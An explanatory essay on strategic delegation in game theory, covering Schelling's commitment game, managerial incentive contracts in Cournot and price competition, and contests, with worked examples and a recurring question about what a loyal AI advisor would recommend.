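# Strategic delegation and whether a loyal advisor would recommend a more aggressive agent

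## The question and the concepts it needs

Strategic delegation means handing decisions to an agent whose aims differ from one's own, because rivals respond differently to that agent. The principal is the person, firm or state for whom the agent decides. The agent may be a manager, a lawyer, an ambassador or an AI system. The idea goes back to work on bargaining from around 1960. In the 1980s, economists used it to explain why the owners of competing firms might want managers who chase sales at the expense of profit. It has recently reappeared in writing about AI, since whoever builds an AI agent can partly choose its aims.

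Suppose a principal choosing an agent asks an advisor who never lies to her and cares only about her interests. If only the principal and the agent are involved, the obvious recommendation is an agent who wants what she wants. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list on delegation, draw on the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that an agent gets more discretion the closer his preferences are to the principal's. If a rival also watches the appointment and adjusts to it, the same advisor may have reason to recommend an agent who wants things the principal does not, such as the rival's ruin, or victory even with losses she would never accept herself. Writers on AI disagree about whether a loyal AI advisor would therefore steer people into giving control to AI agents that race harder.

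A principal can have other reasons to want an agent unlike themselves. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) considers a setting with no competitor and argues for choosing an agent whose beliefs differ from the principal's. In strategic delegation, by contrast, the principal benefits from the mismatch because of its effect on the rival.

### Schelling's argument

The best-known statement of the idea is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling gave the examples of extortionists who send "thugs and sadists" to collect, and governments that conspicuously give authority to a military commander whose motives everybody knows. In both cases, carrying out a threat is usually unprofitable once it has failed, so the target may doubt that the person behind it would go through with it. The target has less reason to doubt a collector who enjoys hurting people. Schelling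 concluded that it can therefore be rational to "select irrational partners or agents".

He thought states did this too. He read the American defence agreement with Nationalist China partly as a way to shift the decision to respond onto a government whose resolve was less in doubt, and he noted that people were making a similar argument for European control of nuclear weapons.

A small game in the book shows the mechanism. The rival moves first and can hold back or press, then the principal can stand firm or give way. Schelling labelled the moves only with numerals, and the table below uses these names instead.

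| | Rival holds back | Rival presses |
|---|---|---|
| Second mover stands firm | principal 5, agent 2, rival 3 | principal 0, agent 1, rival 2 |
| Second mover gives way | principal 0, agent 1, rival 4 | principal 1, agent 0, rival 5 |

Without an agent, the principal makes the second move herself. If the rival presses, she gets 0 by standing firm and 1 by giving way, so she gives way. If the rival holds back, she stands firm and gets 5. The rival can foresee both responses. It gets 5 by pressing and 3 by holding back, so it presses, and the principal gets 1.

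If the principal irreversibly hands the second move to the agent, he prefers to stand firm whatever the rival has done, since this gets him 2 rather than 1 if the rival held back and 1 rather than 0 if it pressed. Pressing now gets the rival only 2, less than the 3 it gets from holding back, so it holds back and the principal gets 5. Schelling pointed out that even if she had to pay the agent's 2 herself, she would keep 3, compared with 1 without him.

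The agent need not be irrational. He does the best he can for himself, but his payoffs differ from the principal's. He would act differently from her only if the rival pressed, in which case he would give up the 1 that she would have saved. A rival who understands the situation never presses, but one who has not heard about the agent, or has misjudged him, does, and the principal is then worse off than if she had kept the move.

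### Commitment and backward reasoning

The appointment in Schelling's game is a commitment, meaning a choice that others can see and that its maker cannot easily undo. Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, describe competing firms' commitments in much the same way, as durable decisions that rivals observe before the competition begins.

Economists study such situations as games in two stages. In stage one the principals choose their agents, and everyone sees the choices. In stage two the agents play against each other. Economists solve the game by starting at the end. For every possible pair of agents, they work out how the pair would play if each agent made a best response, which is the choice that best serves a player's aims given what the other player does. They then return to stage one and work out which agent each principal should pick, given the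 other principal's pick and the play that will follow. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept from the game theorist Reinhard Selten that rules out empty threats. The principal in the table could announce that she will stand firm, but anyone who reasons backwards from the last move will ignore the announcement, since she would lose 1 by standing firm when the time came.

In stage two, the agents pursue their own aims, but the principal still judges the outcome by hers and need not adopt the agent's.

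With human agents, the choice in stage one is limited by who is available and what a contract can make them want. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect that limit to loosen. They sketch a "preference selection game" in which people choose their AI agents' objectives and the agents then bargain over a surplus. They raise the possibility of a race to the bottom that destroys some of the surplus. They draw on *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Conitzer (2019) argued that AI researchers have to treat preferences as something to design. He also observed that whoever writes the algorithm for one or more agents has a strong form of commitment power. Software also makes it easier to build a conditional agent, one whose conduct depends on which agent, contract or program the other side has chosen. For example, Hadfield and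 Koh mention AI agents that could base their play on each other's source code.

### Direct gain and strategic gain

A principal can profit from an agent in two ways. One is a direct gain, which is what the principal gets from the agent's greater speed or skill when the rival's behaviour is held fixed. For example, suppose the owner of a fruit stall with one competitor across the aisle hires an assistant who serves customers twice as fast. She takes in $40 more a day, even though the competitor does exactly what he did before.

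Suppose instead that she hires a man known across the market for wanting to sell everything on his stall. He orders too much fruit and cuts prices late in the day to sell it. If the competitor didn't react, this would cost her $10 a day. But the competitor hears that he is coming and brings half the usual stock, which is worth $30 a day to her. This $30 is a strategic gain, which is what a principal gains because the rival sees who the agent is and changes its behaviour. She is $20 a day better off with him, even though his decisions alone are worse than the ones she would make herself.

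The split can be written down in general. Let $V(k, r)$ be the principal's payoff when the agent has aggressiveness $k$ and the rival behaves in way $r$, where $r$ itself depends on $k$. Then

$$\frac{dV}{dk} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial k} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{dr}{dk}$$

The first term on the right is the direct part. The second is the strategic part, which multiplies how much the rival's behaviour matters to the principal by how far the agent's character shifts that behaviour. This is a simplified form of the decomposition in Bagwell and Wolinsky. Their main result is that whenever the rival reacts, the equilibrium choice in stage one differs from the choice that would be best if the rival did not react.

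The formula also shows why a little aggression can benefit the principal with little direct loss. An agent who is an exact copy of the principal already does what is best for her given the rival's behaviour, so the direct term is zero and a slight change in his preferences in either direction does her almost no direct harm. The strategic term is generally not zero at that point. So if the rival backs down at all in response, some departure from the principal's own preferences will benefit her, at least in a model where everything varies smoothly and the rival observes the agent clearly.

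A version of this appears in trade policy. A government that subsidises its exporter in effect makes the firm more aggressive than the country would like. For any given foreign output, the firm sells too much, and the country earns less than it would without the subsidy. In the model that Bagwell and Wolinsky describe, the country still gains from the subsidy because the foreign firm responds by producing less.

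Most discussion of delegating work to AI concerns direct gain. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to reduce friction in markets by acting as personal shoppers that research products and check prices. An owner would want this help even if the agent shared her aims exactly and no competitor ever found out about it. Strategic delegation concerns strategic gain, which comes from how rivals respond to the agent. Real appointments can involve both. If a rival gives up on a market because it sees that the new agent is fast, the owner has a strategic gain from speed on top of the direct one. Even so, the speed and capability of AI agents are not reasons to make them more aggressive than their owners.

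### Whether the rival backs down

The competitor across the aisle brought less fruit. If he had cut his own prices instead, the zealous assistant would have been a mistake on two counts.

Economists call actions strategic substitutes when a rival's best response to more aggression is to back down. In Schelling's example, the first driver to be visibly insured against every contingency no longer has any incentive to avoid an accident, so the other driver has to yield. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching summary of a 1984 article by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, gives a business example called the top-dog strategy, in which a firm enters a market on a large scale so that Sony stays out.

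With strategic complements, a rival's best response to more aggression is to become more aggressive too, so appointing a more aggressive agent does not help. Similarly, if the people at one table in a noisy restaurant bring a loud friend, those at the next table have to raise their voices to hear each other, and soon both tables are shouting.

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer coined the terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements". Their working paper *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983) distinguishes them by whether more aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises its competitors' marginal profit, which is roughly what a competitor would earn from being slightly more aggressive itself. They stressed that knowing whether firms compete on price or on quantity isn't enough to tell which case applies, because either kind of competition can produce either case, depending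 on how demand behaves.

A matching response is not always harmful. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, each of two workers wants to work hard only if the other does, and each benefits when the other works harder. Their efforts are strategic complements, and a hard-driving agent helps both. The problem in the restaurant example arises because the actions are strategic complements and the response is also harmful.

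The other complication is that the rival may not respond at all. Conitzer describes two self-driving cars that can each be Aggressive or Defensive. Aggressive is better for each car whatever the other does, though both would do better if both were Defensive. (He uses the example to ask whether two cars running the same software should reason differently.) Simply showing the other side that one's car is Aggressive gains nothing, because the other car's best response is Aggressive either way, so the strategic term is zero. The insured driver's advantage depends on facing someone who would rather yield than crash.

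### What makes advice loyal

A loyal advisor tells its one principal the truth and recommends what best serves that principal's interests. Each part of this does some work.

An advisor can recommend a harsh agent and still be truthful, because strategic delegation is not a bluff. Schelling gives the example of a man who wants to persuade a seller that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he simply says so, the claim is false and the seller may not believe it. But he can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet makes the claim true, and he need only show the seller the contract. Hiring an aggressive agent works the same way. It does not require deceiving the principal or the rival, and it works only if the rival knows the truth about the agent.

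An advisor loyal to one principal, unlike a mediator, counts the rival's losses only as far as that principal minds them. This matters because advice that is good for each principal separately can be bad for all of them when all of them follow it. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) notes that in the standard model of firms that choose how much to produce, every firm would prefer that nobody delegated.

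Loyal advice also has to count everything the principal cares about. For a firm, that may be little besides profit. Other principals care about their reputation or about what is done in their name, and nearly all have some interest in keeping control, if only because circumstances change and agents can perform badly. That interest is stronger when the agent is an AI system. Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising, so a principal who orders a slightly more aggressive agent may get something else. An advisor that counted the gains from the rival's retreat but not the loss of control would overstate the net benefit. It should recommend the more aggressive agent only if the direct and strategic gains together exceed everything the principal gives up, including control, valued at what it is worth to her.

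The loss of control often produces the strategic gain. The principal in Schelling's table gets a payoff of 5 because she cannot take the move back, so an advisor cannot promise her both the rival's retreat and full control.

An agent's aggressiveness and the difficulty of recalling it are separate properties, though they are easily confused. An aggressive agent competes harder than its principal would when deciding alone. A handover means giving an agent decisions that the principal cannot easily take back. Schelling distinguished the two properties. He wrote that an agent can strengthen a commitment because its instructions are hard or impossible to change, like a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An agent can also strengthen a commitment because it has incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than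 the private citizen it covers, since it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

In the game in the table, the principal gets 5 only if her agent is committed to standing firm, by temperament or by instruction, and she cannot overrule him. If she gives the move irrevocably to an agent who shares her preferences exactly and is free to use his judgement, he gives way when pressed, as she would, and she gets 1. She also gets 1 if she appoints the aggressive agent but can overrule him at no cost, because the rival foresees that she will step in and give way to save her 1, and so presses. An AI agent that pursues exactly its owner's aims but has no off switch is therefore a handover without aggression. If an owner approves each decision of an AI agent built to value a competitor's losses, there is aggression but no handover.

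## The model in which an aggressive manager pays

The agent in Schelling's game helps his principal because he would carry out a threat. Competition between firms usually involves no threats, but in the 1980s economists showed that an owner can still gain from a manager who competes harder than she would. In the model, two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make.

John Vickers set out the argument in 1985 in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, which Daughety (1989) reprinted in a collection on oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers). Vickers began with Schelling's passage about thugs and sadists and applied it to companies. He argued that the most profitable firms are not necessarily the ones that try to maximize profit.

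His first example has the same structure as Schelling's game. A monopolist would earn more by tolerating a newcomer than by fighting it, but the newcomer will stay out if it knows that the monopolist's managers would rather fight.

Vickers also considered two firms that will both stay in the market. Lambertini and Trombetta note that he showed delegation is a dominant strategy when such firms compete once, meaning each owner does better by delegating, whatever the other does.

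Two articles worked out what the owners would write into their managers' contracts. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) found that firms with separate owners and managers do not maximise profit. When these firms choose quantities, they end up closer to perfect competition, in which sellers have no power over the price, than they would if every manager pursued only profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) reached the same conclusion and also examined how it changes when owners are unsure about demand or costs.

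### The contract

Fershtman and Judd described two firms, each with an owner and a manager. The owner, who could be a board of directors, wants the highest expected profit. In stage one, both owners write contracts at the same time, before they know exactly what demand or costs will be. In stage two, the managers learn the demand, the costs and each other's contracts, and each decides how much to produce. The price then settles where buyers take everything the two firms have made. Economists call this Cournot competition.

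The contract rewards the manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

$$O = \alpha \times \text{profit} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{revenue}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the manager cares only about profit. If it is below 1, he also cares about sales for their own sake. Since profit is revenue minus costs, this means he counts only a fraction $\alpha$ of the costs. For example, a manager whose $\alpha$ is 0.6 treats a product that costs $30 to make as though it cost $18, so he makes more of it than a profit-seeking manager would, even though he has nothing against the other firm.

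The manager costs the owner the same whatever $\alpha$ is, even when his pay rewards sales she doesn't want, as long as he doesn't mind risk and plenty of other people could do the job. His pay consists of a fixed salary plus an amount proportional to $O$, and she can lower the salary until his total expected pay matches what he could earn elsewhere.

In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let managers with some bargaining power negotiate their contracts with owners. They found that owners may then end up with managers who simply maximise profit, rather than aggressive ones, depending on the degree of bargaining and on how different the two firms' products are.

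Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, agrees with earlier critics that maximising a weighted mixture of sales and profit is acceptable in theory but hard to put into practice. Brady also thinks that managers usually set a firm's objectives themselves, under the board's oversight. Fershtman and Judd had partly anticipated both points. They noted that their results would be the same if managers proposed the contracts and investors chose among them, and that an owner can hire someone already known to be aggressive instead of using a formula.

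### A worked example

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, simplified the model to test it in a laboratory. In their version, the price is 60 minus the total output of the two firms, and production costs nothing. Without costs, profit and revenue are the same, so how a contract weighs them makes no difference. Instead, the owner gives the manager a bonus of $k$ for each unit sold. This has the same effect as letting him ignore $k$ of the cost of each unit, so the manager above who treats a $30 cost as $18 in effect has a bonus of $12 per unit.

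If the firms make $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, manager 1 maximises

$$(60 - q_1 - q_2 + k_1)\,q_1$$

Another unit brings him the price plus the bonus, but it also lowers the price by 1 on each of the $q_1$ units he is already selling. He stops expanding when the two effects balance, which happens when $60 - q_1 - q_2 + k_1 = q_1$. His best response to the other firm's output is therefore

$$q_1 = \frac{60 + k_1 - q_2}{2}$$

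Manager 2's best response has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

$$q_1 = \frac{60 + 2k_1 - k_2}{3}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{60 + 2k_2 - k_1}{3}$$

and a price of $(60 - k_1 - k_2)/3$.

Owner 1 can now work out which bonus to offer. She cares only about profit, which is price times output. If she raises $k_1$ by 1, her firm's output rises by 2/3 and the price falls by 1/3. The higher output is worth 2/3 of the price to her, and the lower price costs her 1/3 of her output. She should therefore keep raising the bonus until her output is twice the price, that is, until $60 + 2k_1 - k_2 = 2(60 - k_1 - k_2)$. This gives

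$$k_1 = 15 - \frac{k_2}{4}$$

If neither owner offers a bonus, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 20 and each firm earns 400. If owner 2 still offers none, owner 1's best bonus is 15. Her manager then makes 30 units and his rival makes 15. The price falls to 15, and her firm earns 450 while the other earns 225.

These outputs are the same as if firm 1 chose its output first and firm 2 then responded. Economists call a firm that can move first a Stackelberg leader. In *Strategic incentives for market share*, Ritz (2005) points out that an owner gets the same advantage if she is the only one to give her manager strategic incentives. Both firms still choose their outputs at the same time, but manager 2 knows what manager 1's contract will lead him to do.

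Owner 2 can do the same calculation. The only pair of bonuses at which neither owner wants to change hers is 12 and 12, since $15 - 12/4 = 12$. Huck and colleagues therefore gave each owner a choice between a bonus of 12 and no bonus. The table shows the resulting profits, with firm 1's first.

| | Owner 2 offers no bonus | Owner 2 offers 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 offers no bonus | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
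| Owner 1 offers 12 | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

If owner 2 offers no bonus, owner 1 earns 448 with the bonus and 400 without it. If owner 2 offers the bonus, owner 1 earns 288 with it and 256 without it. She earns more by offering it in both cases, so an honest advisor who cares only about her profit will recommend it without needing to predict what owner 2 will do. Owner 2's advisor will recommend the bonus for the same reason. If both owners follow this advice, each earns 288, whereas each would earn 400 if neither offered the bonus.

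Neither advisor has made a mistake or concealed anything. Owner 1's advisor can tell her that both owners would be better off without bonuses and still recommend one, because she can choose only her own manager's contract. If she alone gives up the bonus, her profit falls from 288 to 256.

The recommendation holds even if the owners don't both choose a bonus of exactly 12. When other bonuses are available, the best one depends on what the rival offers, but a bonus of 12 beats no bonus as long as the rival's bonus is below 36, three times the level that the two owners would settle on.

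The table shows only profit, so a loyal advisor must also weigh the owner's loss of control. The bonus adds 48 to the owner's profit if the rival has none and 32 if the rival has one. If she values the control she would lose at more than 48, she should do without the aggressive manager whatever the rival does. If she values it at between 32 and 48, the advice depends on what the rival's owner is likely to do.

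### Where the gain comes from

Suppose owner 1 offers a bonus of 12, owner 2 offers none, and manager 2 keeps making 20 units. Manager 1 then makes 26 units, the price falls to 14, and firm 1 earns 364, which is 36 less than without the bonus. If the rival doesn't react, the bonus just makes the manager produce too much.

But manager 2 knows about the bonus. If he expects firm 1 to make 26 units, each unit he sells will bring in less, so his own best output is only 17. With less competition, manager 1 wants to make slightly more than 26, which gives manager 2 a reason to cut a little further. They end up making 28 and 16 units. The price recovers to 16, and firm 1 earns 448.

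The owner's direct gain is therefore −36 and her strategic gain is 84, so she is 48 better off. All of the benefit comes from the other firm producing less.

The size of the benefit depends on how strongly the rival reacts. Here, firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit that firm 1 makes. Ritz showed that this reaction is why an owner gains from rewarding her manager for something other than profit. In his model, the owner benefits from putting a positive weight on market share when the rival manager responds to more output by producing less, which means that outputs must be strategic substitutes. If firms compete by setting prices instead, the owner can benefit from a less aggressive manager for the same reason. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so she would want her manager to maximise profit.

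The aggressive manager looks incompetent if he is judged by his decisions alone. His rival produced 16 units, so firm 1's most profitable output was 22 units, which would have sold at a price of 22 and earned 484. He produced 28 and earned 448. An owner reviewing the year might conclude that he had wasted 36 in profit.

But she could never have earned the 484. If her manager had always made the most profitable choice, manager 2 would have known this and made 20 units instead of 16, and her firm would have earned 400. So she earns more with a manager who isn't trying to maximise her profit.

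A loyal advisor's recommendation therefore also depends on when the owner asks. Before the appointment, the advisor recommends the manager who will make 28 units. If she asks after the rival has irrevocably made 16, the advisor recommends making 22. But as in Schelling's game, a rival that expects her to follow the later advice will not back down.

### When costs differ or are uncertain

The two firms in the example have the same costs. Fershtman and Judd's formulas show that both owners always lose from mutual delegation in that case, but not always when one firm can produce much more cheaply than the other.

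Suppose that the price is 90 minus total output, and that unit costs are 10 for firm 1 and 30 for firm 2. If both managers maximise profit, the firms earn about 1,111 and 178. If both owners choose their best contracts, the firms earn 1,152 and 32, and firm 1's market share rises from about 71 percent to 86 percent. Firm 1's owner is better off when both owners appoint aggressive managers, so an agreement to stop would reduce her profit.

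Fershtman and Judd counted the lower-cost producer's larger share as a gain in efficiency. They also noted that buyers get more goods at lower prices. In the example where each firm has a bonus of 12, the price is 12 instead of 20.

Owners also have to write contracts before they know everything about the coming year, but uncertainty about the size of the market makes little difference. If owners don't know how steeply the price will fall as output rises, the best contract stays the same. If they don't know the highest price that buyers would pay, they can use its average.

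Uncertainty about costs does change the contract. Fershtman and Judd found that it makes owners less willing to depart from profit, but that they depart further when the two firms' costs tend to move together. If both firms face the same distribution of costs, the weight on profit is

$$\alpha = \frac{6(1+v^2) - a/\mu}{5 + (4+r)v^2}$$

Here $a$ is the highest price anyone would pay, $\mu$ is the average unit cost, $v$ is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its average, and $r$ is the correlation between the two firms' costs.

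For example, let $a$ be 90 and the average cost 30. If both owners know the cost will be exactly 30, the formula gives a weight of 0.60 on profit and 0.40 on sales. These weights are equivalent to a bonus of 12 per unit, as in the example without costs. Now suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be 15 or 45. If the two costs are independent, the weight on sales falls to 0.25. If the firms always have the same cost as each other, it falls to 0.28.

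Uncertainty weakens the incentive because the contract makes the manager ignore a fixed fraction of his costs. When costs turn out high, he ignores a larger amount and overproduces at the worst time. The owner cannot adjust the contract once she learns the costs, so she chooses a milder one in advance.

Correlation matters because it affects whether the rival's costs are also high in those expensive years. If a bakery's costs rise because flour has become expensive, its rival's costs rise too, so the bakery still sells a fair amount and benefits more from any further cut in the rival's output. If its costs rise because its own oven has broken down, it sells little and benefits less from such a cut.

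The printed theorem is mistakenly worded as if the weight on profit rises with the correlation. In the formula, the weight falls whenever it is positive, as the abstract also implies. Fershtman and Judd could not prove that owners always give positive weight to sales when costs are uncertain, though they knew of no counterexample.

### Rivals who cannot be pushed

Fershtman and Judd needed uncertainty for another reason. If an owner knew exactly what demand and costs would be, she could order her manager to make a set number of units. In the example where price is 60 minus total output, suppose both owners order 20 units. Each firm earns 400, and neither owner can gain by switching to an aggressive manager, who would make 26 units against the rival's fixed 20 and earn the firm only 364.

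Both owners offering bonuses is still an equilibrium when such orders are possible. But Fershtman and Judd conceded that owners who could foresee everything would probably settle on the orders, since both firms earn more that way. They thought real owners would rarely do this, because a manager with fixed orders cannot respond if demand collapses or costs rise. Owners hire managers partly to respond to such changes.

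A fixed order can still be aggressive. If manager 2 is free to respond, owner 1 does best by ordering her manager to make 30 units, which earns her 450. A bonus of 15 would give her the same result, but the order doesn't change what her manager wants. An advisor could therefore recommend an aggressive order instead of an aggressive manager, at least in a predictable market.

Ritz studied contracts that tie a manager's pay partly to market share. A manager with such a contract produces more than one who cares only about profit, and a rival has a harder time manipulating him into backing down. Ritz found that an owner does better with these contracts than with bonuses for revenue or output. When both owners use them, the firms compete less fiercely than they would with those bonuses, but both still earn less than they would if both owners rewarded only profit.

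## When the same theory recommends a gentler agent

The manager with the bonus earned more for his owner only because the other firm cut its output. If a rival responds to aggression with aggression instead, then by the same calculation the owner can earn more with a gentle manager, who gives some weight to the rival's success.

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, put both possibilities into one model, which they built for a laboratory experiment. Two principals each appoint an agent. If a principal's own agent chooses $x$ and the rival's agent chooses $y$, she gets

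$$ax - bx^2 + cxy$$

and the rival gets the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are positive, but $c$ can have either sign. If $c$ is positive, a higher $y$ makes it worth choosing a higher $x$, so the choices are strategic complements. If $c$ is negative, they are strategic substitutes. The sign of $c$ also determines whether the rival's choice helps or harms the principal, since each extra unit of $y$ changes her payoff by $cx$.

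The principal decides how much her agent cares about each side. He maximises $\lambda$ times her payoff plus $1-\lambda$ times the rival's. If $\lambda$ is 1, he wants exactly what she wants. If it is below 1, he also wants the rival to do well. If it is above 1, the weight on the rival is negative, and he will sacrifice some of her payoff to reduce the rival's. When both principals choose the best weight given the other's choice, they both choose

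$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{c}{2b}$$

So the theory recommends a gentle agent when $c$ is positive and an aggressive one when $c$ is negative.

To see where the formula comes from, compare when the agent stops raising $x$ with when the principal would like him to stop. The agent stops when

$$a - 2bx + \frac{cy}{\lambda} = 0$$

The rival's agent follows the same rule, so each extra unit of $x$ changes $y$ by $c/(2b\lambda)$. Each unit of $y$ is worth $cx$ to the principal. Taking the rival's response into account, she wants $x$ to rise until

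$$a - 2bx + cy + \frac{c^2x}{2b\lambda} = 0$$

The last term is the strategic gain. The two sides are alike, so $x$ equals $y$, and the agent stops where the principal wants him to if $1/\lambda = 1 + c/(2b\lambda)$. Rearranging this gives the formula.

The strategic gain contains $c^2$, so it is positive whether $c$ is positive or negative, and the principal wants her agent to choose a higher $x$ than she would choose herself. If $c$ is positive, a higher $x$ helps the rival, so she needs an agent who likes helping the rival. If $c$ is negative, it hurts the rival, so she needs one who likes hurting the rival.

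### One market, two recommendations

Potters and Yang took their numbers for both cases from one market. In it, two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each firm's unit sales equal 8 minus its own price plus 0.8 times the other firm's price.

If the firms set prices, $a = 8$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.8$. Prices are strategic complements here, and the best weight is 0.6. If the firms set quantities, the same demand gives $a = 40$, $b = 25/9$ and $c = -20/9$. Quantities are strategic substitutes, and the best weight is 1.4. The table shows what the two owners earn, with owner 1 first.

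| | Firms set prices, special agent has $\lambda = 0.6$ | Firms set quantities, special agent has $\lambda = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner appoints the special agent | 44.4, 44.4 | 73.5, 73.5 |
| Only owner 1 does | 45.6, 58.3 | 75.7, 66.1 |
| Both owners do | 67.2, 67.2 | 67.2, 67.2 |

The right-hand column has the same pattern as the bonuses in the earlier quantity example, and both owners end up with 67.2 instead of 73.5.

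In the left-hand column, each owner earns more with a gentle agent whatever the other does. When both appoint one, their payoffs rise from 44.4 to 67.2. An advisor who cares only about owner 1 should therefore tell her to hire an agent who puts a 40 percent weight on her competitor's profit.

Without agents, both firms charge 6.67. If owner 1 appoints the gentle agent and her rival doesn't react, the agent charges too much and she loses 3.2. But the rival sees that her firm will no longer price so low and raises its own price to 7.64, which leaves her 1.2 ahead overall.

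Her rival gains 13.9 without appointing anyone. An owner who cares only about profit has no reason to mind, but one who also wants to earn more than her rival might turn the gentle agent down. A loyal advisor would have to respect that choice.

### Price competition

Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, studied contracts that pay a manager according to his own firm's profit plus some multiple of the rival's. They found that owners of firms with competing products choose a positive multiple when the firms set prices and a negative one when the firms set quantities. They also found that the final prices and quantities are the same in both cases, as long as demand is linear and each unit always costs the same to make.

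In the market above, firms without such managers charge 6.67 if they set prices and 14.29 if they set quantities. With the best contracts, they charge 12 either way. Without those contracts, price competition is fiercer because a firm that undercuts a rival with a fixed price can take many of its customers. A rival with a fixed quantity lets its price fall until it has sold everything, so undercutting it wins fewer customers. Owners therefore make their managers gentler when firms set prices and more aggressive when firms set quantities.

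The best contract for a manager depends on whether the rival firm sets a price or a quantity, regardless of which his own firm sets. Suppose firm 1 sets a price and firm 2 sets a quantity. Miller and Pazgal's formulas imply that equally loyal advisors would recommend an aggressive manager to owner 1, because her rival sets a quantity, and a gentle one to owner 2.

Buyers lose from the gentle managers, who nearly double the price in this example. *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2020) points out that owners can partly collude this way without any agreement. Price-setting firms could also keep prices up by threatening a price war against anyone who undercuts, but only if they cared enough about future profits. The contracts keep prices up even if the firms compete just once.

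The effect is large when the products are close substitutes. Price competition normally leaves firms with almost identical products almost no profit. If both owners use these contracts, however, the two firms together earn about three-quarters of a monopolist's profit in Delbono and Lambertini's formulas. Delbono and Lambertini argue that competition authorities should look closely at any contract that rewards a manager for a rival's profit.

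### Contests between equals

A race for a patent or a large order differs from both kinds of market, because each side spends money or effort to win a prize and the loser doesn't get its spending back. Economists call this a contest. In the simplest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

Suppose the prize is worth $V$ to both sides. If one side spends $x$, its rival chooses $y$ to maximise

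$$\frac{y}{x+y}V - y$$

An extra unit of effort raises the rival's chance of winning by $x/(x+y)^2$. The rival stops when this is worth exactly the one unit it costs, which happens when $(x+y)^2 = xV$. Its best response is therefore

$$y = \sqrt{xV} - x$$

The slope of this response is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{V/x} - 1$. If neither side can commit in advance, both spend $V/4$, where the slope is zero. If one side spends slightly more or less, the rival doesn't change its effort, so a small commitment brings no strategic gain.

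Larger commitments don't help either. If the prize is worth 100, a side that visibly commits to a given level of effort can expect these results.

| Committed effort | Rival's best response | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 40% | 24 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 60% | 24 |
| 64 | 16 | 80% | 16 |

The rival backs down when it faces an effort of 64, but the committed side spends more on that effort than it gains from the retreat.

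Possajennikov (2008) proved in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* that commitment brings no gain in a much wider class of two-sided contests between equals, as long as extra effort has constant or diminishing returns. He also described an exception that other economists had found. If a side's chance of winning depends on its effort raised to a power between about 1.41 and 2, a small lead in effort raises that chance much more, and a side can gain by committing to something other than the usual effort.

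Possajennikov (2010) showed in *On Delegation in Contests and the Survival of Payoff Maximizing Behavior* that the best agent in a two-player contest is one who tries to maximise his principal's payoff. An owner in a contest between two equal sides therefore has no strategic reason to want an agent unlike herself.

Clients sometimes gain from agents who try less hard. *In Defense of Lawyers* (Wärneryd, 2000) found that both sides in a dispute can prefer a rule that forces them to use lawyers, even though neither would gain from committing itself in advance. In the contest above, suppose each client has to hire a lawyer, cannot see how hard he works, and pays him only if he wins. Each client does best to offer a third of the prize if the other does the same. The lawyers are then fighting over 33 instead of 100, so each puts in an effort of about 8 instead of 25. Each client expects to keep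 33, compared with 25 without lawyers.

The rule has to be compulsory for both clients. If only one has to use a lawyer on these terms, the other would rather fight in person, and a loyal advisor would recommend it, because she would win three-quarters of the time and have an expected payoff of 56.

### Favourites, underdogs and larger fields

Contests between equals are a special case. Dixit (1987) found in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* that a favourite who can commit will choose more effort than they would without commitment, while an underdog will choose less.

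Suppose winning is worth 150 to the favourite and 100 to the underdog. If neither can commit, the favourite spends 36 and the underdog 24, and their expected payoffs are 54 and 16. If the favourite can commit first, it spends 56.25. The underdog cuts its spending to 18.75, and the favourite's expected payoff rises to 56.25.

If the underdog can commit first, it does best to spend only 16.7. The favourite then reduces its effort slightly, to 33.3, and the underdog's expected payoff rises from 16 to 16.7. If the underdog committed to 36 instead, the favourite would increase its effort to about 37.5, and the underdog's expected payoff would be only 13.

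The difference comes from how each side responds when the other tries harder. An underdog cuts back because extra effort is now less likely to change the result. A favourite has more to gain from extra effort because the contest has become closer. In this model, a contestant responds by increasing its effort if it supplies more than half of the total, and by reducing it if it supplies less.

The favourite's payoff is highest, at 66.7, when the underdog commits first. *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups* describes a similar earlier result, in which the underdog always wants to move first and the favourite is happy to wait. In that paper's own model, where groups compete through representatives, both sides want to move first, and the more radical group chooses a representative more radical than itself.

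Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested commitment in an experimental contest. Favourites who moved first spent more than expected without that advantage, and underdogs often chose the best response. Together they spent significantly more of the prize's value than the theory predicts without commitment.

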